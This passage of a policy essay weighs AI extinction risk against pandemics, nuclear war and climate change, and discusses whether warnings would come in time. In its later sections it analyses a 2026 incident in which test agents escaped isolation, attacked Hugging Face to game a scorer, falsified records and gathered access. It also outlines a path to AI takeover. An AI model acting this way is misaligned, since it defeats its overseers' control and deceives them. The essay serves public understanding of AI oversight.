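The example assumes that the year will settle the question. In 1979 an American panel led by Jule Charney estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 2013. Anyone who had postponed action until scientists narrowed the range would still have been waiting 34 years later. Information about what AI systems can do arrives much faster, but information about whether people can control them may not, especially if models behave well whenever they recognise a test.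 Research produces such information, so the value of waiting is a reason to postpone restraint and fund research in the meantime.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose a compromise in which strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. They want companies to make "if-then" commitments until governments have such rules. Each commitment would specify the safety measures a company will take if its system shows a particular dangerous ability. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale their measures up and adjust them as conditions change.

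This keeps most of the benefit of waiting, because developers bear the heaviest costs only if the capability arrives. But the milestone has to come before the danger by at least the time it takes to build the safeguard. If that takes two years and the length of tasks AI systems can handle keeps growing at the rate the UN panel cites, developers would have to start when systems could handle tasks only 1/11 to 1/64 as long as the dangerous ones. They would also need tests that a model cannot manipulate.

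### A climate panel for AI

Many proposals for AI are modeled on the IPCC. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI that would convene experts to build scientific consensus, as the IPCC does for climate and another panel does for the ozone layer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a leading role to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

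The UN's scientific panel on AI is the closest equivalent to the IPCC so far. Its 40 members come from every region, and like the IPCC it informs governments without recommending policies, but it works much faster. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI panel wrote its July report in about a month and a half and published its study of the Hugging Face incident in September. The UN has no power to review or approve the panel's findings.

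That independence removes one weakness of the IPCC model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and that it had tended to understate the pace of change. They expected AI developers to press for low estimates too. Consensus has a similar effect even without outside pressure. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, said at the launch that 40 scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim. In a United Nations transcript, she calls the report "the floor of our concern".

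Neutral language has also drawn criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, making those people harder to hold accountable. The panel may face questions about its independence from advocates. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and two days after the panel's September study appeared, he asked the Security Council to support licensing of the most advanced AI.

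When the panel's first report came out, the UN secretary-general said, "We can no longer say we did not know", and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). Governments have had a shared assessment of climate change since the IPCC's first report in 1990, but it did not lead to timely action. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, and its work informed the treaties of 1992 and 2015. But for most of that time the main obstacles to action were the cost of replacing fossil fuels and the interests of those who sold them, and better science could not remove these.

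The treaty that protects the ozone layer had easier conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, available substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and financial help that made it attractive to poorer countries. An AI panel can help build scientific consensus. Bengio told the Security Council that he was confident people could build AI that demonstrably stays under control, and that he was working on it. If he succeeds, governments would have something like a substitute to agree on, and they would give up much less by showing restraint.

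## Ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war

The most widely quoted comparison of AI with other dangers is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement leaves out climate change. It adds AI to a list of dangers that governments already take seriously but draws no lesson from history, and critics dispute whether AI belongs on the list.

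### What the signatories signed

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, according to Goudarzi (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Some signatories had worked on the other dangers. Alan Robock is a climate scientist who has spent decades modelling the effects of nuclear war, and Angela Kane had been the UN's high representative for disarmament.

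A short preamble explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* brevity would unite experts who disagreed on specifics.

Taken literally, the sentence is about priority, which should depend on how likely a danger is, how much harm it would do and how far effort would reduce it. Someone could therefore sign it while thinking nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from AI. The sentence also compares unlike things, since it sets the worst possible outcome of AI beside pandemics and nuclear wars of every size.

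Many people understood the statement to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. Engadget titled its article *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, and CIO Dive reported that the signatories were "equating" the risks. The Center had encouraged this reading by giving its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, Hendrycks also drew historical lessons that the statement omits. He called for the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb, said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19, and asked for as much effort as countries had put into avoiding nuclear war. Someone can reject these lessons and still agree that the risks deserve similar priority, which does not imply that AI would kill as suddenly as a missile or that inspectors could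 control it as they control uranium.

### It has never happened

Pandemics have killed millions of people and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, but AI has never come close to wiping out humanity. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, draws this contrast in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), where he calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns", more so than AI doom.

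But no pandemic or nuclear attack has come close to killing everyone either, so the evidence that one could is indirect. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024) cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Robock and his colleagues reached that figure by linking models of soot, climate and harvests. Such a war would still not cause extinction, and Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

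Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence about what one would do. Similarly, the lack of nuclear disasters before 1945 was no evidence about how dangerous atomic bombs would be.

Still, the three dangers differ in how much of the path to disaster people have observed. Scientists can check parts of the nuclear-winter calculation against the cooling that follows volcanic eruptions, and Hiroshima showed what a single bomb does to a city. People have seen only the early steps of an AI disaster, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Extinction is much further from those early steps than a global famine is from a regional one.

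### No mechanism

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected that the statement names no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Andrew Ng made a similar complaint in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter he published about a week after the statement. He could see how AI might spread bias or put people out of work, but not how it could cause human extinction. But he respected several of the signatories and promised to talk to people who might explain it.

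The organisers did not specify how AI might cause extinction because the signatories did not agree on a mechanism. Hendrycks suggested some mechanisms that week in an email to CBS, and *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) lists AI-designed bioweapons among them. Vermeer's team later examined the possibilities in more detail, starting with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought nuclear weapons would not cause extinction. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable.

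In each scenario, the AI would need control of the necessary weapons or factories and an objective that led it to cause extinction. It would also have to get people to help it, hide its actions for long enough, and keep operating after those people had died. Vermeer concluded that this would be immensely hard but that it was "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI system that had permanently taken control would not need a single, quick weapon, because it could take as long as it liked and past genocides required little technology. This answers the demand for one decisive weapon well, but it relies on the earlier claim that AI could take control and keep it.

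Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, doubt that claim because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and want to preserve humanity, at least until machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories. They expect such automation to take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. Their argument is persuasive about an AI that attacks soon, but less reassuring about one that cooperates until it no longer needs anyone, since companies would be automating those factories for commercial reasons.

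### Attention and power

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published on the same day as the statement, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat and the pandemic was not over, but Lazar and colleagues believed that most signatories thought runaway AI still required a major scientific advance. They argued that the company heads who signed should have shut down their data centres if they really feared their existing systems. They also expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to become dangerous long before a rogue AI did.

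The point about urgency does not account for the lead time a response may need, but the point about limited attention is harder to answer. Richards and colleagues note that governments pass only so many laws each year and that researchers cannot study everything. They support some research on extinction from AI but do not think this risk should rank with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, because that would take attention from surveillance, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on workers. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi quotes, went further and accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft and wasted energy.

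Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make the public worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

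The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that they distracted participants from those harms. However, the drop was just short of significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

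These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not distract people from other harms. They are much weaker evidence about legislators, because participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a committee with time for one bill has to choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, may be more worrying for advocates. It found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising people, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective.

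Lazar and colleagues also feared that rules against rogue AI would give more power to the companies whose leaders had signed the statement. They distrusted people who wanted both to profit from a danger and to be trusted to contain it. The statement itself recommends no rules, and many of its signatories were academics. But a licensing system may well cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, so legislators have good reason to ask who would gain from it, though the answer doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

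### All-or-nothing thinking

In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. They would rather compare AI to nuclear winter, in which damage spreads unpredictably from one system to another. They think AI already causes this kind of disruption through disinformation and political polarisation.

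All-or-nothing thinking is dangerous because it makes almost any harm short of total destruction look acceptable. A government that believes a rival's lead in AI would be that destructive may accept a reckless race to prevent it. But this objection applies more to how people understood the statement than to its text, which compares AI to pandemics, which unfold over months, and has a preamble that mentions "a broad spectrum" of risks. The word "extinction" does encourage all-or-nothing thinking, since a species either survives or dies out, and a disaster that killed a billion people would not count as extinction.

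### Where the probabilities come from

Ranking dangers requires at least rough probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that nobody has a usable probability for extinction from AI. A forecaster can derive a probability from the frequency of similar past events, deduce it from a reliable model or, less reliably, make a judgement. Insurers use frequencies for car accidents. Astronomers combine the first two methods for asteroids, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones.

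Natural pandemics happen often enough that analysts can estimate their frequency by counting them, as the earlier estimate did with the five since 1918. There is much less data on nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the annual risk had been 5 per cent, the chance of going that long without one would have been less than 2 per cent, so the risk was probably lower. But that chance is 44 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent and 92 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the record is only weak evidence for choosing between those two. Analysts also have to make judgements about crises and near misses, and use models to estimate how many people would die, whereas for extinction from AI they have only judgement.

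Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less.

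A good track record would not show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars.

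Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on the essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for bans, but it doesn't apply to safety research, which restricts nobody.

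Another reader pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of how much it would change the risk (*p* − *q* in the earlier inequality), not just an estimate of the risk itself. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters who both put the risk at 3 per cent may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

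### How far the guess decides the ranking

Expected deaths between now and 2100 show how sensitive the ranking is. Suppose pandemics keep arriving every 21 years and each kills 15 million people, roughly the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021. Suppose also, purely for illustration, a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion. The probability of extinction, which would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive, comes from the tournament.

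| Danger | Assumption up to 2100 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 3.5 pandemics, 15 million deaths each | 53 million |
| Nuclear war | 5% chance of 5 billion deaths | 250 million |
| AI, median superforecaster | 0.38% chance of extinction | 32 million |
| AI, median AI expert | 3% chance of extinction | 249 million |
| AI, upper quarter of AI experts | 12% chance of extinction | 996 million |

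In expected deaths, AI ranks below pandemics using the superforecasters' median probability, level with nuclear war using the AI experts' median, and far above both using a probability of 12 per cent. The nuclear estimate is almost as uncertain. If the chance of war were 1 per cent instead of 5, expected deaths would fall to 50 million, slightly fewer than for pandemics.

The table includes only people who are alive now. Anyone who also counts people who might be born in the future will regard extinction as far worse than five billion deaths, and may rank AI first at almost any probability of extinction. Richards and colleagues liken this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Their objection is fair when losses are treated as infinite, but it does not affect the rows above, where the losses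 are finite and the disagreement is about the probability.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers the benefit of acting instead of the size of the danger. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He means 0.1 of a percentage point. Cutting a 3 per cent risk by a thousandth would save only about 250,000 lives. Either result would easily justify a research institute, but the reduction is an assumption, and nobody has shown how to measure a theorem's effect on the risk of extinction.

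### The comparison in 2026

According to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a warning from Anthropic revived the dispute in September 2026. Gowers was still undecided when he wrote his essay the following month. He had always worried more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be.

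A RAND (2024) assessment for the US government covered AI along with nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes an October 2026 assessment of 17 threats by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The commission gave only two of them "extinction potential" this century, and rated both as unlikely. These were nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create bioweapons. Natural pandemics were among the other 15, each of which could cause the avoidable loss of more than a billion years of healthy life, or about as many as two Covid-19 pandemics. Obesity had the largest avoidable loss, at 23.1 billion years.

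The commission's ranking supports part of the 2023 statement. It puts AI level with nuclear war and above natural pandemics in its potential to cause extinction, but its AI category covers people misusing AI, not a system that escapes control. The commission left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has created any yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. A sceptic could exclude superintelligence for the same reason.

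The categories also overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes 18 months of work with experts on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, and concludes that AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers and also adds new ones. Deaths from a pathogen designed with AI would belong under both AI and pandemics, so a table that lists the two separately could count them twice or miss them.

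Sceptics still object to the vagueness of the danger. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, as finding it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, explains why this matters, using a standard formula:

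risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is the probability of the harmful event, exposure is what it could harm, and vulnerability is the share that would be lost. Every extinction risk has the same exposure, because each threatens everyone. For a pandemic, epidemiologists can estimate hazard and vulnerability from past outbreaks. Benthall complains that for AI, people have not even said precisely what the hazard is.

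Vermeer thinks people can act without settling the ranking. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and AI safety research, all of which would also reduce harms that are much more likely than extinction.

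## Whether a clear warning would come in time

Vermeer's measures make sense without further proof that AI is dangerous. Limits on AI development would cost far more, and many people would therefore postpone them until a clear warning comes. Advocates of early action reply that people will dispute every warning, or that the first undisputed one will come too late.

### Smoke in the waiting room

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) is the best-known version of this reply. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when two actors sat with them and ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups made up of three students with no actors, nobody reported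 the smoke, even when it made them cough.

If each student in a group had behaved as students did alone, the chance that at least one of the three would react was

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98.

In fact, someone reacted in only three of the eight groups, or 38 per cent. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning everyone knows about the alarm and knows that the others know, so people can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky points out that people respond more readily to an alarm than to smoke under a door, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire, since most alarms are false.

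He applies this to AGI, AI that matches human ability across the board:

1. People hesitate to act on an uncertain danger mainly because they fear looking foolish.
2. Only a sign that everyone accepts would remove that fear.
3. People will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself.
4. Anyone who waits for an accepted sign will therefore wait too long.

To support the third premise, Yudkowsky notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then flew two years later, and that Fermi had doubts about a chain reaction in 1939. Milestones are also easy to explain away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

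Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody could achieve within two years. Most of the panel agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, two answered tentatively, and one of them named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggle to say what can't be done within two years have no basis for confident predictions about the next ten.

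The third premise has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed several milestones that people once proposed as signs of AGI, including victory at Go, without wide agreement that AGI was close. But it distinguishes a fire alarm, which signals that AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive could still agree that existing systems have done something dangerous.

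The first premise is harder to defend. Yudkowsky's test is to imagine that everyone accepted a 50 per cent chance of AGI within some number of years and thought a given policy was the right response. Someone who would then feel comfortable supporting the policy was probably worried about other people's opinions, not about the evidence. But many people would still hesitate because the policy was expensive or might not work, and an alarm would not remove those doubts.

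### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but denies that they need an alarm to overcome it. Alarms often fail to do so. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm rang while smoke entered the room, and the people sitting with actors still stayed. Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is often because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, or come from an authority that will be annoyed with anyone who stays. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay at LessWrong adds that people practise responding to alarms from childhood.

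Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger in stages. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says they can, and a third goes to look. She gives two examples and knows of no single alarm in either. A few biologists worried about recombinant DNA, and concern grew until the Asilomar meeting, though other scientists kept objecting until the end. Several countries banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which followed concern among smaller groups. People can therefore decide how much evidence they need before acting, and allow for everyone around them trying to look calm. Grace does not think the lack of an alarm gives people a reason to act on AI if they saw none before.

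Later research also limits what the smoke experiment can show. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a meta-analysis found that the presence of others does not make people less likely to help in violent or dangerous emergencies, and can make them more likely to. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* more cautiously describes the bystander effect as weaker when people see the situation as dangerous. Both findings concern harm that witnesses can recognise. They suggest that people will hesitate less once AI has visibly done serious damage, but that won't help much if the first such damage is irreversible.

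Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when it sounds, and they don't risk looking frightened because there is no fire yet. The "if-then" commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want from AI companies would work the same way. Companies would have to write them before an emergency, so Grace's reply also supports some early action.

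### Small failures first

On a more optimistic view, weaker AI systems will fail in small ways before stronger ones can fail disastrously, and people will fix the causes in time. If this is right, waiting for evidence is reasonable.

A simple model shows what it requires. Suppose small incidents happen at a steady rate of *a* per year and catastrophes at *b* per year, only a share *r* of the incidents prompts a serious response, and the response takes *D* years. The chance that the response is ready before the first catastrophe is

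*ra* / (*ra* + *b*) × e^(−*bD*).

If a small incident happens every two years on average, a catastrophe happens every 20 years on average, and a response takes five years, the chance of completing a response before the first catastrophe is 71 per cent when every incident prompts one. It falls to 56 per cent when only one incident in four does. These rates are invented, and real ones would change as AI improved, but the example shows that the risk of responding too late can be large even when small incidents are ten times as common as catastrophes.

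In the historical cases, warnings often came early enough but had too little effect. Governments negotiated seriously over international control of nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Hiroshima was a catastrophe, but it was also a timely warning about a much larger nuclear war. SARS showed what a coronavirus could do more than 16 years before Covid-19, yet most countries were unprepared.

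Chernobyl fits the optimistic view better, because engineers had found part of the fault beforehand. In 1983, tests of a reactor of the same general type at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. The designers knew of this flaw but had not corrected it by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor. Engineers then modified the remaining reactors of that type. Five months after the accident, governments adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Before 1986, governments already knew enough to write both treaties.

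These examples show that a correct warning may change little until after the disaster, so small AI failures may not be enough to prompt action in time. All of the examples come from dangers that did great harm, so we can't use them to estimate how often people ignore warnings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The company meant to keep the AI agents apart from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

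Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since they already had a way to get the answers and believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check how they got them. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face was outside their task but attacked it anyway, while others refused.

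Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and mainly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident.

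OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. In early July security staff dealt with a resulting outage without understanding its wider significance, and the company restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents were in contact again. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

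This sequence fits Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, which is that an organisation careless enough to need a warning is usually too careless to respond well to one. OpenAI's later response fits the law less well. The company called the incident a "warning shot", paused one stage of training for its latest models, and still had its largest planned run on hold in late August. It also began monitoring agents' written reasoning in tests that it had not previously monitored this way. OpenAI estimated that such monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The need for these changes was visible in May, but OpenAI made them only after another company had suffered harm.

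### What followed, and what the incident caused

Earlier incidents had drawn much less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, recalls that in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several attacks. Over the following months, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The essay suggests that the July incident drew more attention partly because it was a good story and because the companies stressed that it mattered. This supports Grace's claim that people can make an alarm, but it also means companies may influence which incidents become alarms.

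Politicians reacted quickly. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure (The National, 2026). The following week Sam Altman was in Washington to push for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked him for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Later that month Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

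California sued on 16 November. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

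The letters and the subpoena are about the incident, so it clearly caused them. It also gave California a central allegation, but the state was already supervising OpenAI. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI the year before, which required security commitments. Other states had their own complaints. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* describes a lawsuit, filed before the July incident, that accused the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks.

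There is less evidence that the incident caused the bills. They came after it, and their evaluations resemble the testing Casar had asked for. But people had proposed similar rules for years, and AI was advancing quickly in the meantime. Earlier drafts or the sponsors' accounts might show what the incident changed. Even OpenAI cites both the incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as reasons for its new safeguards.

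The response so far is closer to Grace's picture of gradually rising concern than to Yudkowsky's of people sitting in the smoke, but investigations have come much faster than rules. One of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft in December, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it that month, they would have started in mid-2028, almost two years after the break-in.

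### What would count as a warning of catastrophe

An incident is a warning of catastrophe only if the same causes could produce a catastrophe. The attacks on Mexican agencies show that AI can help a criminal do great damage, but a person chose the targets. An incident is a warning of a loss of control only if an AI system did something that nobody wanted, the system did not simply misunderstand the task, and better security alone would not remove the cause.

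The July incident meets the first condition, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It meets the second at least for the agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. Whether it meets the third is disputed.

There is a good case for blaming poor security. A reader of Cotra's essay on the incident asked why OpenAI had not used machines without internet access. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software controls from its public products could reduce its models' tendency to break into other systems during this test more than a hundredfold. But it also found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This suggests that training had strengthened the behaviour, and that isolation would have contained it but not removed it. Axios' *AI's agent containment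 problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Experiments could help settle this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be allowed to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. The incident would be a weaker warning if the behaviour disappeared once developers corrected one faulty kind of training exercise than if the behaviour kept returning in different forms.

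Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives a more alarming interpretation in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident "feels like" more than half the way from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Agents had risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and had tried to falsify records of their actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Cotra expects that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months. As the company handed over more work to AI, such a group might gain control of the company's security and its development of later models, and eventually of systems that governments and armies depend on.

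Her estimate of "more than half the way" is a judgement about distance, not a probability, and nobody knows whether the remaining steps are as easy as the first ones. She acknowledges that the agents, which were aiming for a passing score, did not try very hard to hide or to plan for the long term. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. This gives modest support to the argument that AI systems will seek such things because they help with almost any goal. But collecting access during a test is far from keeping power while people try to take it back.

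Cotra also doubts there will be another warning this clear, because later agents may be better at hiding what they have done and companies may play down what they find. This is a more serious problem for the optimistic view than for Yudkowsky's, since small failures can prompt correction only if somebody notices them.

### What is still speculative

Companies have already temporarily lost control of AI agents. Agents escaped OpenAI's control for days and harmed another company. After OpenAI announced this, Anthropic checked its own records and found three less serious cases, and Meta disclosed another in August. People can now count such incidents, but the count depends on companies looking for them and reporting them.

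A lasting loss of control is still speculative. Developers regained control each time, but five recoveries are weak evidence about the odds. If 45 per cent of such incidents led to a permanent loss of control, five recoveries in a row would happen about one time in twenty. More capable systems may also behave differently. No one has shown that AI systems would try to keep control indefinitely, that they could do so against determined opposition, or that the result would be human extinction. The events of July provide a little evidence about the first claim, less about the second, and almost none about the third.

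AI agents have now acted against their developers' restrictions outside a laboratory exercise, so anyone who was waiting for that evidence has it. Waiting for a permanent loss of control before acting would mean waiting for the catastrophe itself, but tests of whether agents hide from their operators or resist being shut down could provide indirect evidence sooner.

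## False alarms and the choice of examples

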